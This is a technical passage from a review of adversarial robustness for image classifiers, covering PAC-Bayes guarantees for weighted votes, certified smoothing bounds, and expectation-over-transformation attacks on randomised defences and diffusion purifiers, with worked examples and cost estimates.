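On 1 and 7 with the $\ell_2$ budget, the averaged risk of the undefended vote under PGD_U was 26.3%, while plain PGD fooled the same vote on 24.5% of the images. Vidot and colleagues call the second figure the worst-case risk, but by their own theorem the worst-case risk can't be lower than the averaged risk. There are several possible explanations, some of which the published figures make unlikely.

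Separate training can't be the cause, since both figures are for the same vote. The choice of test images can't be the cause either, because a true maximum over the ball would be at least as high as the average on every image.

The two runs may have started PGD from different random points. If PGD had a 25% chance of success on every image, the difference between two runs on 2,000 images would have a standard error of 1.4 points, so a difference of 1.8 points could be chance. But the random start is unlikely to matter that much for every image. If PGD had a 50% chance of success on a fifth of the images and the random start did not affect the outcome on the rest, the standard error would be 0.7 points, and a difference of 1.8 points would be hard to attribute to chance.

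Some noisy copies also lie outside the ball, but usually only slightly under the $\ell_2$ budget. The excess can be larger under the $\ell_\infty$ budget, but the averaged risk does not exceed the error under the plain attack in any of the six $\ell_\infty$ tasks. If the excess length caused this reversal, it should appear in those tasks first.

A difference in the attacked model should have produced the opposite result. Vidot and colleagues aim PGD_U at the prior vote, so if they had aimed plain PGD at the tested vote instead, plain PGD should have been the stronger attack.

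The remaining explanation is that PGD itself is weak. Twenty steps of $b/20$ from a random start do not reach the maximum, so the attack misses perturbations that would succeed, and adding noise can produce some of them by chance. It is less clear why noise should turn more failed attacks into successes than the reverse, because with a flat decision boundary the two effects would roughly cancel. The noise may push every image towards the same digit, which would help the attack on one class and hinder it on the other. A tester could check this by adding the noise to unattacked images and counting the errors for each digit.

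Small reversals are more common for the averaged-max risk. On coats and shirts with the $\ell_\infty$ budget, the vote of sign voters trained with PGD_U has an averaged-max risk of 40.3%, compared with an error of 39.4% under plain PGD. This is less surprising, because the noisy copies give the attack a hundred chances to cause an error and can fall outside the ball.

### The earlier experiments with random networks

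The random networks of the first version, tested with 50 copies per image, gave different results. On digits 1 and 7 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1, the undefended vote had an averaged risk of 27.23% and an averaged-max risk of 27.28% under PGD_U, a difference of about one image in 2,000. Nearly every image failed on either all of its copies or none, so the extra draws found almost no additional failures.

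These two risks come from separately trained votes, which limits what we can conclude from the tiny difference between them. On 5 and 6, the averaged-max risk was slightly lower than the averaged risk (27.19% against 27.20%), which is impossible for one vote tested on one set of copies. Still, the gaps are small in almost all the rows for this budget. The smoother networks were apparently less sensitive to the noise than the trees of the final version.

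Training with PGD_U lowered the averaged risk on 1 and 7 to 15.5% and the guaranteed limit from 68.5% to 28.6%. The paper's baseline is an ordinary network under plain PGD. Training that network on PGD examples raised its error from 12.4% to 23.9% on 1 and 7, and from 19.9% to 31.8% on 4 and 9. Such training normally lowers this error, so the baseline is a poor standard for judging the vote.

With a budget of 0.3, the risks on the digits 1 and 7 were between 43% and 55%, not much better than guessing, and the guarantees exceeded 100%. Vidot and colleagues attribute this to the strength of the perturbations, which can change each pixel by up to 30% of its range. But the budget alone doesn't make the task impossible, since Mądry and colleagues, whose network design Vidot and colleagues borrowed, kept 93.2% accuracy on all ten digits under a single PGD run with the same budget. Mądry and colleagues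 had more training images, and their network had fixed weights.

### From the average voter to the vote

A measured risk applies to the images in the test. The guarantees extend it to new images from the same source, but by way of a different quantity, the average loss of the individual voters. For a perturbed image, this loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - y\, \mathbb{E}_{h \sim Q}\, h(x+\epsilon)\right).$$

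It is 0 if all voters give the correct answer with full confidence and 1 if all are wrong with full confidence. Let $r$ be its mean over random examples and perturbations. Whenever the vote errs, the weighted average has the wrong sign or is zero, so the loss is at least ½. The images on which the vote errs thus contribute at least $R/2$ to $r$, and

$$R(H_Q) \le 2r.$$

The same argument works for the averaged-max risk if one takes the highest loss among the $n$ copies.

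The factor of 2 can make the bound very loose. If 101 equally weighted voters each err independently on 40% of the images, their majority vote errs on only about 2%, yet the bound is 80%. Once the voters' average loss reaches 50%, the bound is at least 100% and guarantees nothing, however accurate the vote is.

The guarantee also depends on how confidently the vote errs, because it doubles the loss. A narrow error has a loss close to ½ and correctly counts about once, but an error shared by nearly all sign voters has a loss close to 1 and counts almost twice. This probably explains why the guarantee on 1 and 7 was 77.0% for the undefended sign voters and 63.8% for trees with outputs between −1 and +1, although the measured risks were about the same (37.5% and 38.4%).

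The next step bounds $r$ by its measured value $\hat r$ on the $m$ images used to learn the posterior. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of these images and their perturbations, every posterior $Q$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{kl}(\hat r \,\|\, r) \le \frac{1}{m}\left[\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) + \ln\frac{m+1}{\delta}\right],$$

$$\mathrm{kl}(\hat r \,\|\, r) = \hat r \ln\frac{\hat r}{r} + (1-\hat r)\ln\frac{1-\hat r}{1-r}.$$

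$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ is the average of $\ln(Q(h)/P(h))$ over voters drawn from $Q$, and it measures how far the learned weights have moved from the prior. The guarantee is twice the largest $r$ that satisfies the inequality.

The first version of the paper used $m = 5{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, and chose the prior from 100 candidates, which adds $\ln 100$ to the bracket. If the measured loss is 10% and the divergence is 100, the right-hand side is about 0.023, the largest possible $r$ is 17.7%, and the guarantee for the vote is 35%. With four times as many images and the same divergence, the guarantee would be 27%.

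### Why extra copies do not tighten it

The number of copies $n$ does not appear in the bound. Making 100 copies of each of 5,000 images gives 500,000 perturbed images, but copies of the same image are not independent. Vidot and colleagues therefore use a theorem for dependent data, which divides the data into groups whose members are independent. Here $n$ groups suffice, each with one copy of every image. The sample size in the bound is then the total number of perturbed images divided by the number of groups, $mn/n = m$.

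No general bound can count each copy of an image as a separate sample, because it has to hold even when all the copies produce the same result.

### The guarantee for the worst of n copies

For the averaged-max risk, the final version of the paper computes two limits. In the tighter one, every voter faces the copy that is worst for that voter:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \mathbb{E}_{h \sim Q} \max_{j \le n} \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - y_i h(x_i + \epsilon_{ij})\right) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(2\sqrt{m}/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

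Doubling this sum gives the limit for the vote. This limit is pessimistic because all voters actually receive the same copy. The looser limit starts from the copy that is worst for the voters' average and adds a total variation term to account for their disagreement.

For each voter, let $\rho$ be the distribution that puts all its weight on that voter's worst copy. Vidot and colleagues average the $\rho$ of all voters to get a common distribution $\pi$ over the copies. The distance between $\rho$ and $\pi$ is $1 - \pi(\text{that voter's worst copy})$. If all voters have the same worst copy, the distance is 0. If four equally weighted voters each have a different worst copy, the distance is ¾ for every voter. After doubling, it adds 1.5 to the guaranteed limit, which is then above 100% even for a vote that never errs.

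This happened to the trees with graded outputs. On 1 and 7 with the $\ell_\infty$ budget, for votes trained and tested with PGD_U, the limit was 12.3% without the total variation term and 146.1% with it. For sign voters, the figures were 12.2% and 12.7%. A sign voter usually gives the same answer on all 100 copies, so they tie for the worst. If the program breaks ties in the same way for every voter, it selects the same copy for each of them and the term almost vanishes. Graded outputs practically never tie. A larger $n$ adds more copies on which the voters' selections can differ, so this guarantee, unlike the averaged one, can get worse with more draws.

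Even the tighter limit is looser than necessary. Without an attack, all the copies of an image are identical, so the two risks are equal. The sign votes on 1 and 7 then erred on 0.5% of the test images, but the guarantee was 1.7% for the averaged risk and 9.9% for the averaged-max risk. Most of the gap between the two guarantees presumably comes from the square root, which adds the same amount whatever the measured loss, while the kl inequality adds much less when the loss is near zero. With 5,000 images, 100 candidate priors, a measured loss of 0.3% and no divergence from the prior, the square root gives a guarantee of 7.7% and the kl form gives 1.7%. The proof derives the kl form before weakening it to the square root, so a tester can use the kl form directly.

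### What has to be fixed in advance

The guarantees hold for any perturbation distribution that does not depend on the images used to compute the guarantees. An attack on the posterior vote would break this condition because the posterior is learned from all $m$ images, so each image's perturbation would depend on all the others. Vidot and colleagues therefore attack the prior vote, which was trained on a separate set of images.

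They did look at the $m$ images when choosing the prior, since they trained for many epochs (passes through the training data) and kept the prior that did best on these images. To account for this, they require each of the $T$ candidates to satisfy the bound with error probability $\delta/T$, so that all $T$ bounds hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$. In the example with a divergence of 100, choosing among 100 candidates raises the guarantee by only about a third of a percentage point.

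A more serious drawback of attacking the prior is that the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who targets the finished vote. Suppose the prior gives equal weight to 100 voters, 99 of which rely on the same few pixels. An attack on the prior vote will mostly change those pixels. If the remaining voter ignores them, the posterior can put all its weight on that voter, with a divergence from the prior of only $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$. With 5,000 images and no measured errors, the guaranteed bound on the error is below 1%, but an attack on that voter might still succeed on every image.

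The guarantee on the averaged risk does not require the noise. The theorem allows a distribution that always returns the same perturbation, so a tester could run plain IFGSM against the prior vote and obtain a valid bound on the error under that attack. This bound may be more useful than the one with noise, because the noise often undid the attack.

For random networks, Vidot and colleagues also did not include a term for the error of estimating the vote from a sample of networks, so the guarantees in the first version are approximate.

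### Later guarantees for stochastic and smoothed classifiers

An upper limit on the averaged risk doesn't limit the worst-case risk, because the worst-case risk is the larger of the two. Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues (2024) raise this objection against Vidot and colleagues in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks*, and bound the worst case directly. Jin, Yi and Huang (2025) give a related guarantee for a majority vote in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*. Both add Gaussian noise to the input as part of the classifier, so the guarantees don't apply to an ordinary network or to the votes of decision trees.

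| | Classifier | Perturbations covered | Guarantee on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vidot and colleagues | Weighted vote | Random draws around an attack on the prior vote | Below 100% for the defended votes in the first table |
| Mustafa and colleagues | One randomly drawn network, smoothed with input noise | Every perturbation shorter than a fixed $\ell_2$ radius | Below 100% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 |
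| Jin and colleagues | Vote over random weights and input noise | Every perturbation within an $\ell_2$ radius that differs between images | A formula, with no value reported |

Mustafa and colleagues draw a network from the posterior and use it to classify many noisy versions of the input. The smoothed network returns the most frequent class. If this class has probability $p > ½$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, no perturbation shorter than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can change the answer (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.977$, this bound is about 1.

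They then count an image as an error if the smoothed network misclassifies it or if its certified radius is smaller than the chosen budget. This count is at least the number of images an attacker could get misclassified within the budget. A PAC-Bayes inequality of the same kind as the one above extends this bound to new images. PGD is used only in training, and the guarantee doesn't depend on any particular attack, so it covers every attack within the budget, including future ones.

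The certified limits stayed close to the results on held-out images. Smoothing was essential. Ordinary networks under PGD did worse than the limits certified for the smoothed networks. The noise level also restricts the budget that can be certified. Mustafa and colleagues used 10,000 noisy versions per image to estimate $p$. Even if all of them agree, the estimate can only show that $p$ is at least about 0.9993, which certifies a radius of about 0.8 for $\sigma = 0.25$. Their limits for that noise level indeed collapsed at budgets of 0.7 and above.

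A certificate takes about 45 billion forward passes, because each of 300 random networks must process about 10,000 noisy versions of each of the 15,000 CIFAR-10 images left after training the prior. Training and certification together took about 30 hours on eight A100 GPUs.

The bound includes a term that corrects for using 300 sampled networks in place of the full posterior. The theorem in the main text divides this term by the number of images, but the appendix version divides it by the number of networks. The appendix must be right, since the uncertainty comes from the 300 networks. At a measured error of 10%, with 30,000 images, the term adds 6.6 percentage points in the appendix version and 0.6 in the main-text version. If the published curves use the main-text version, they are several points too low.

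The budgets are also not directly comparable with the $\ell_2$ budget of 1 in the tree experiments, because Mustafa and colleagues standardised their images, which divides pixel values by their standard deviation. The standard deviation for MNIST is about 0.31, so if their budgets refer to the standardised images, a budget of 1 is about 0.31 on the original scale.

Jin and colleagues average over random weights and input noise together and return the most likely class. Their theorem limits the share of new images on which the vote errs under any perturbation within the image's own certified radius, which their experiments compute as

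$$\sigma\sqrt{-2\ln\left(1 - (\sqrt{p_A} - \sqrt{p_B})^2\right)},$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of the most likely class and the runner-up. For 99% and 1% the radius is 1.80$\sigma$. For 51% and 49% it is 0.02$\sigma$. A low error under this definition therefore doesn't mean that most images withstand a fixed budget. By the definition of a certified radius, the vote can't change its answer within it, so the error under these perturbations equals the ordinary error. The limit is indeed the same as in their theorem for unperturbed images.

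The limit depends on the spectral norm of each layer's weights, which is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch its input. For a network with three layers of 100 units, spectral norms of 1, a required margin of 1 and MNIST-sized images, the theorem allows noise with a standard deviation of only a few millionths of the pixel range. Even with 60,000 training images, the term added to the measured error is above 1,000, and a limit has to be below 1 to be useful.

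In their experiments, Jin and colleagues chose the largest noise that lowered accuracy by about 2% on MNIST and 5% on the other datasets. They used the theorem to justify penalising large spectral norms in training, through a substitute that made training only 0.5% to 3.3% slower. The certified radii grew modestly on all four datasets. These gains support the training method but do not give a numerical guarantee for new images.

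## Attacking a classifier that changes between runs

PGD_U adds noise to test points around the one where the attack ended, but this can't correct the gradients that led there. For example, a linear classifier might draw its 784 weights afresh for every run, each with a standard deviation ten times its mean. A drawn weight then has the opposite sign to its mean 46% of the time, so an $\ell_\infty$ attack on one draw moves 54% of the pixels in the right direction and 46% in the wrong one. Its average damage against the next draw is therefore only 8% of what it could have been. Noise of up to 0.01 per pixel doesn't change this average, so 100 noisy copies are on average no more effective than the original attack.

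### Averaging over the model's draws

The attacker doesn't know which draw will classify the image, but can aim for a high average loss over all draws:

$$\max_{\epsilon \in B}\ \mathbb{E}_{\Theta}\left[ L(f(x+\epsilon, \Theta), y) \right].$$

If the distribution of $\Theta$ doesn't depend on the image, the gradient of this average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{\Theta}\left[ L(f(x,\Theta), y) \right] = \mathbb{E}_{\Theta}\left[ \nabla_x L(f(x,\Theta), y) \right].$$

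Athalye and colleagues base expectation over transformation (EOT) on this identity. The attacker can't compute the right-hand side exactly, but can estimate it from $K$ draws $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_K$. The PGD step becomes

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+B}\left( x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left( \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_x L(f(x^t, \theta_k), y) \right) \right).$$

The identity covers random weights and random input noise, but not the random branching of decision trees, because the branching probabilities depend on the image. For such trees, the attacker also has to differentiate those probabilities or, as Vidot and colleagues did, average over the paths exactly.

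For a single pixel, let $g_k$ be the gradient from draw $k$ and $\sigma^2$ its variance. The draws are independent, so their variances add up, and dividing the sum by $K$ divides its variance by $K^2$:

$$\mathrm{Var}\left( \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k \right) = \frac{K\sigma^2}{K^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{K}.$$

The standard error falls only with $\sqrt{K}$, so halving it takes four times as many draws. For the linear classifier with random weights, one $\ell_\infty$ step to the edge of the ball gives:

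| Draws $K$ | Pixels moved the wrong way | Share of the possible damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 8% |
| 10 | 38% | 25% |
| 100 | 16% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | over 99% |

### More draws per step or more steps

An attack with $T$ steps can use fresh draws at every step, and the errors of successive gradients then partly cancel. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, cite a standard result for smooth, convex problems, where the remaining error after $T$ well-chosen steps is of order $1/T + \sigma/\sqrt{T}$. Averaging $K$ gradients replaces $\sigma$ with $\sigma/\sqrt{K}$, which gives

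$$\frac{1}{T} + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{KT}}.$$

The second term depends only on the product $KT$, the total number of gradients. When this term dominates, 100 steps with ten draws each do about as well as 1,000 steps with one. The attack's loss is not convex, so this is only a rough guide.

The exchange also requires smaller steps. The next table shows the results of PGD on the same random linear classifier, starting from the original image. It lists how far, on average, the pixels end up from their original values in the right direction. Dividing this distance by $b$ gives the share of the possible damage that the attack achieves.

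| Draws per step $K$ | Steps $T$ | Step size | Gradients | Average offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | $b/10$ | 20 | $0.15b$ |
| 100 | 20 | $b/10$ | 2,000 | $0.96b$ |
| 1 | 2,000 | $b/10$ | 2,000 | $0.50b$ |
| 1 | 2,000 | $b/100$ | 2,000 | $0.93b$ |

With one draw of the classifier per step, each pixel follows a random walk that drifts slowly in the right direction. Large steps keep moving it away from the edge of the ball, however long the attack runs, while small steps keep it close to the edge but take more than 1,000 iterations to get it there.

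Experiments on real defences are consistent with this. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) used $K = 1$ to repeat five published EOT attacks on randomised defences. The original attacks had succeeded on every image, using between 4,000 and 100,000 gradients each. Without averaging, and in three cases with smaller steps, the attacks still succeeded on 96.1% to 100% of the images. Against a defence that randomly resizes and pads the image, the repeated attack used 200 gradients, compared with 30,000 originally.

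Averaging gradients over several random draws helped when the defence was more random. Gao and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to ImageNet pictures and tried to make the classifier give a particular wrong label. With 1,000 gradients per image, the attack succeeded on 40.3% of the images when it took 100 steps and averaged ten draws at each, and on 34.8% when it took 1,000 steps with one draw at each. They also found that random transformations lost nearly all their protective effect once the model was trained further on transformed images. Defenders need this training to recover accuracy, so a tester should attack the final model.

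Taking more steps can't replace using more draws per step when the gradients are skewed. Suppose a pixel's gradient is +1 in nine of ten draws and −20 in the tenth. The average is −1.1, so the pixel should move down, but an attack that takes the sign of one draw at a time moves it up in 90% of the steps. The standard deviation is 6.3, so it takes about 33 draws per step just to reduce the standard error to the size of the average.

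Momentum is a way to average over steps that takes less computation. The attacker adds each new gradient to a decaying sum of the old ones. If each old gradient keeps 90% of its weight from one step to the next, and the true gradient hardly changes, the sum is as precise as an average of 19 independent draws. The drawback is that some of the gradients come from earlier positions of the image.

All of this depends on fresh draws at every step. To stabilise training, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) reused the same draws throughout each attack in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. Reusing draws in a test would remove the averaging over steps, and the attack could exploit peculiarities of the $K$ draws that the next draw doesn't share.

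### Averaging the scores or the losses

An attacker can average the losses of the $K$ draws or compute one loss from their average output. With two classes and cross-entropy, let $s_k$ be the score for the correct class in draw $k$ and $p_k = 1/(1+e^{-s_k})$ the probability it gives to that class. The two gradients are

$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (1-p_k)\nabla s_k \quad \text{(average of the losses)}, \qquad -\frac{\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)\nabla s_k}{\sum_k p_k} \quad \text{(loss of the average)}.$$

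Suppose one draw gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.01. Averaging the losses gives the second draw about ten times the weight of the first, although the second is already wrong. Taking the loss of the average probability instead gives the first draw about nine times the weight of the second, so the attack mainly targets the draw that still supports the correct label.

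Salman and colleagues recommend the loss of the average for attacking smoothed classifiers, and note that earlier attacks based on the average of the losses had not been effective. Their estimate of this loss is biased, because the logarithm of an average over $K$ draws does not, on average, equal the logarithm of the true mean. With $K = 1$ the two formulas coincide, so an attack with one draw per step follows the average of the losses, however many steps it takes.

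They also tried an unbiased alternative that needs no gradient of the network. It multiplies each noise sample by the output it produced and averages the products. They suspect this attack was weak because the variance was too high, which suggests that a small bias matters less than a large variance.

They tested the effect of $K$, the number of draws per step, by attacking smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers with 20 steps and between one and 128 draws per step. One draw did worse than plain PGD on the underlying network without any noise, probably because the noise in a single-draw gradient hurts the attack more than using a slightly wrong model does. The attack grew stronger with more draws, but they saw no noticeable gain beyond 128. That figure is specific to their networks and noise levels, and other classifiers may need fewer draws or many more.

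Sitawarin and colleagues avoid the bias by averaging the logits and taking the difference between the highest wrong score and the correct one. For a given wrong class this loss is linear, so the order of averaging makes no difference. Among the losses they compared, it also had the lowest gradient variance, and the attacks with low variance were the strong ones. Their target applies a random sequence of image transformations and averages the resulting probabilities. On Imagenette, a ten-class part of ImageNet, they found:

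| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 89.0% |
| AutoAttack with averaged gradients | 85.5% |
| Average of the cross-entropy losses | 70.8% |
| Score difference and adjusted backward pass, no momentum | 51% |
| Several momentum terms combined, without the new loss | 23% |
| Score difference, adjusted backward pass and momentum | 6.3% |

The adjusted backward pass gives more weight to the gradient through a network's skip connections (shortcuts around its layers). A tester who only raised $K$ and kept the usual loss could have missed most of this defence's weakness. The attack's success also took more than 1,000 steps to level off. AutoAttack did badly in part because it usually stops at the first wrong answer, which a random classifier can give by chance.

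### When a perturbation fails on the next draw

Däubener and Fischer give an exact condition for classifiers whose scores are linear in the input. Let $m$ be the lead of the correct class over a rival on the new draws, $g$ the gradient of that lead, and $\varphi$ the angle between the perturbation $\epsilon$ and the direction in which the lead shrinks fastest. The perturbation makes the rival overtake the correct class only if

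$$\cos\varphi > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \|\epsilon\|_2 \ge \frac{m}{\|g\|_2 \cos\varphi}.$$

If the lead is 0.5 and the gradient has length 1, a perfectly aimed perturbation needs a length of 0.5. At an angle of 60° it needs a length of 1, and beyond 90° no length is enough. A large lead and a short gradient also protect ordinary classifiers. The angle matters here because the attacker and the classifier use different draws. Averaging the gradient over more attack draws lowers its variance, which reduces the angle.

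The angle never reaches zero, because the classifier's own draws still vary. Däubener and Fischer conclude that the attacker can't fully cancel the effect of randomness. But a related calculation of theirs shows that the remaining angle offers little protection by itself. The expected fall in the lead is the product of the average gradient and the perturbation, however many draws the classifier uses. If the attacker knows the average gradient exactly, the fall is as large as the same perturbation budget could cause in the averaged classifier. When the angle on the new draws is wide, the gradient is also longer, and the two effects cancel.

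Their measurements are consistent with this. They attacked networks with one gradient step and between one and 1,000 draws, and accuracy fell as the number of attack draws rose. Changing the number of draws used for prediction had little effect. With 100 attack draws, a Bayesian network on Fashion-MNIST kept 35.8% accuracy when it predicted from one draw and 36.5% when it averaged 100. The largest change was from 44.7% to 48.0%, for a more variable network whose accuracy on unattacked images also rose, from 79.2% to 85.7%. The attack's $K$ therefore doesn't have to match the number of draws used for each prediction.

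A longer attack probably needs fewer draws at each step than these results suggest, because it can average over steps and a one-step attack can't. Däubener and Fischer make the same point about iterated attacks.

### One procedure and its cost

The procedure below combines EOT with random starts and the noisy copies of PGD_U.

```
Given:  image x with correct label y, budget b, step size alpha
        T steps, K model draws per step, r random starts
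        n noisy copies per start, noise half-width s
        S, the number of draws the classifier averages per prediction

For each of the r starts:
  1. Start    z = x + a random point of the ball of radius b
  2. Attack   Repeat T times:
                draw theta_1, ..., theta_K afresh
                g = gradient with respect to z of the loss
                    of the average score over these draws
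                z = z + alpha * sign(g)       (l2: alpha * g / length(g))
                project z onto the ball and clip it to the valid range
  3. Test     For j = 0, 1, ..., n:
                z_0 = z;  otherwise z_j = z + uniform noise,
                projected and clipped
                classify z_j with S fresh draws and store the label

Keep the results of the r starts separate.
```

Each gradient takes one forward and one backward pass, so the attack takes $rTK$ of each. Testing takes another $r(n+1)S$ forward passes. With each backward pass again counted as two forward passes, the total is

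$$r\left[ 3TK + (n+1)S \right].$$

| Classifier | Settings | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total, in forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed outputs | $r=1$, $T=20$, $K=1$, $n=100$, $S=1$ | 121 | 20 | 161 |
| One random draw per answer | $r=5$, $T=100$, $K=20$, $n=20$, $S=1$ | 10,105 | 10,000 | 30,105 |
| Average of 100 draws | $r=5$, $T=100$, $K=20$, $n=20$, $S=100$ | 20,500 | 10,000 | 40,500 |

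Attacking a random classifier thoroughly can take hundreds of times as much computation as attacking a fixed one. The rules for choosing $n$ are the same as before, and deciding how to count labels that vary between runs is part of scoring.

A small pilot can show roughly how large $K$ should be. The tester computes the gradient of one image for several single draws and takes the average cosine $c$ between pairs of them (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones). In high dimensions, the cosine between an average of $K$ gradients and the true mean is then about

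$$\sqrt{\frac{Kc}{1+(K-1)c}}.$$

For $c = 0.01$, as in the random linear classifier, one draw gives 0.1, 20 draws give 0.41 and 100 draws give 0.71. For $c = 0.5$, five draws give 0.91. The tester can then double $K$ and $T$ in turn until the error rate stops rising. The pilot should include images from midway through an attack, because the gradients may agree less at those images than at the original.

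### Purification by diffusion

Diffusion purifiers are hard to attack with EOT, and the published figures for them have changed a great deal. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove noise in many small steps. The purifier adds Gaussian noise to the incoming image, uses the diffusion model to remove it, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. It usually also draws new noise at every denoising step. With 100 denoising steps, one run of the defence takes about 100 passes through the diffusion model, and the attack has to backpropagate through all of them.

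*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) describes how early evaluations avoided this problem. Most treated BPDA as the strongest attack. BPDA runs the defence normally but approximates its gradient with that of a simpler function, often one that returns the image unchanged. The original evaluation of DiffPure, the best-known purifier, was better because it used the full gradient, but it computed that gradient with a method whose accuracy depends on a numerical solver.

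*ADBM* (2024) computes the full gradient by gradient checkpointing, which saves memory by storing only some intermediate results and recalculating the rest. It combines this with PGD, many steps and many draws. Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, bring together the successive estimates for DiffPure on CIFAR-10:

| Evaluation of DiffPure | Accuracy under attack |
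|---|---|
| AutoAttack, in the original paper | 70.64% |
| PGD with EOT and full gradients, 2023 | 46.84% |
| PGD with EOT and full gradients in *ADBM* | 45.83% |
| Attack with the purifier's randomness held fixed | 16.8% |

In the last row, the attacker now knows the random noise that the purifier will use. Yuezhang and Wei regard the accuracy that survives this attack as genuine robustness, and attribute the other 29 points to randomness making the gradients less useful. They found that the purifier's noise contributes about 170 times as much variance to its output as small changes to the image do. With fixed noise, the purifier shrinks the typical $\ell_2$ distance between perturbed versions of an image from 1.00 to 0.24, which explains the robustness that remains.

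If the attacker can't predict the noise, the 29 points are real protection against the attacks tried so far, and calling only the last figure genuine goes too far. A better loss or optimiser might still remove part of that protection, as happened with random image transformations, and all of it disappears if the system uses a fixed or predictable random seed. A report on a purifier should therefore give both figures and state the assumption behind each.

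Recent evaluations have often used $K = 20$, but the number of steps and the quality of the gradient differ widely.

| Evaluation | Steps $T$ | Draws $K$ | Gradients per input | Gradient through the purifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Divide and Conquer* (2025) | 200 | 20 | 4,000 | Shortened denoising process |
| *TARO* (2026) | 20 | 20 | 400 | One-step approximation |
| Audio purification (2026) | 20 | 8 | 160 | Purifier treated as the identity |

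*Divide and Conquer* (2025) and *NADD* (2026), which also uses 20 draws, both compute the gradient through a surrogate process with fewer, longer denoising steps. *TARO* (2026) uses 20 draws for the defence as well as the attack. This makes the comparison between defences fair in terms of computation, but according to Däubener and Fischer's result, the number of prediction draws should have little effect on robustness.

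The audio row comes from *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), which tested 120 genuine and 120 fake recordings and left out one rival defence because attacking it took too much computation. Treating the purifier as the identity when computing gradients may also weaken the attack considerably. When Sitawarin and colleagues attacked a set of differentiable image transformations, accuracy fell to 26.1% with exact gradients but only to 41.3% with the identity approximation. The audio results could therefore overstate the defence's robustness even if eight draws are enough.

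*AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses AutoAttack with full gradients as its main test, rather than PGD with EOT, so that its results are comparable with those for adversarial training. It does so despite citing evidence that PGD with EOT is more effective against diffusion defences. The comparison is useful, but the reported accuracy is more likely to be too high.

Computation limits which attacks testers can run. The purifier in *Keep It Real* (2025) used only nine denoising steps, so computing its full gradient was feasible. PGD reduced the estimated worst-case accuracy to 14.1% after 100 steps, and the experiment took two days on two A100 GPUs. The accuracy fluctuated between steps because the purifier's noise sometimes caused errors on images that the classifier usually got right.

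Some purifiers also choose the amount of noise separately for each image. The attack in *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) recalculates this amount at every step before it averages the gradients. It starts from the original image, so this report calls it IFGSM with EOT. A random start would be an easy way to strengthen it.

### Randomness that needs no sampling

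Sometimes the attacker can compute the average exactly. Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, describe a defence that shifts an image by a few pixels in every direction, realigns the network's internal features and averages them. With shifts of up to one pixel there are nine versions, so the attacker can run all of them. Under 100 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 kept 46.4% accuracy without the defence, 55.2% with it when the attack ignored the defence, and 52.4% when the attack included every shift. The full attack took eight times as long but had no sampling error, so there was no $K$ to choose.

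In other cases the randomness cancels out. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, multiply all the logits by one random positive number at every run. This changes the output scores but never the predicted label. They designed the defence against black-box attackers, who can see the scores but not the weights. They tested it with the Square attack, which tries random square patches and keeps those that reduce the correct class's lead. At each step, they averaged the scores over $k$ queries. The table gives the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 within 1,000 steps.

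| Defence | $k=1$ | $k=5$ | $k=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random factor between 0.5 and 10 | 40.5% | 50.5% | 55.5% |
| Random factor between 0.5 and 1,000 | 36.3% | 41.2% | 42.5% |
| Slight Gaussian noise on the input | 56.8% | 77.4% | 82.7% |

Averaging helps less against random scaling than against input noise. A scaling factor drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 10 has a standard deviation of about half its mean, so detecting a 1% change in the lead takes thousands of queries.

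But an attacker can do better than averaging. Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the system returns the scaled logits. The random factor cancels in the DLR loss, so a single query is enough. In a white-box attack with the plain score difference, the factor changes only the length of the gradient, which doesn't affect PGD's steps, so PGD_U with $K = 1$ would attack the scaled model exactly as it attacks the original. The results in the table show resistance to one kind of averaging, and an evaluation of this defence should include a loss that removes the factor.

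### Where the average gradient fails

An attack that follows the exact average gradient can still fail if the system returns the answer of one randomly chosen model. For example, suppose two models are each used half the time, their scores for the correct class are $0.05 + x$ and $0.05 - x$, and the original input is $x = 0$. The gradients are +1 and −1, so their mean is zero and IFGSM never changes the input. Yet a step of 0.1 in either direction lowers one score to −0.05, and the system errs in half of its runs.

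If the system averages the scores instead, the result is 0.05 for every $x$, so the zero gradient is correct and no attack can succeed. EOT on the average score suits a system that averages, but it can fail against one that picks a model at random.

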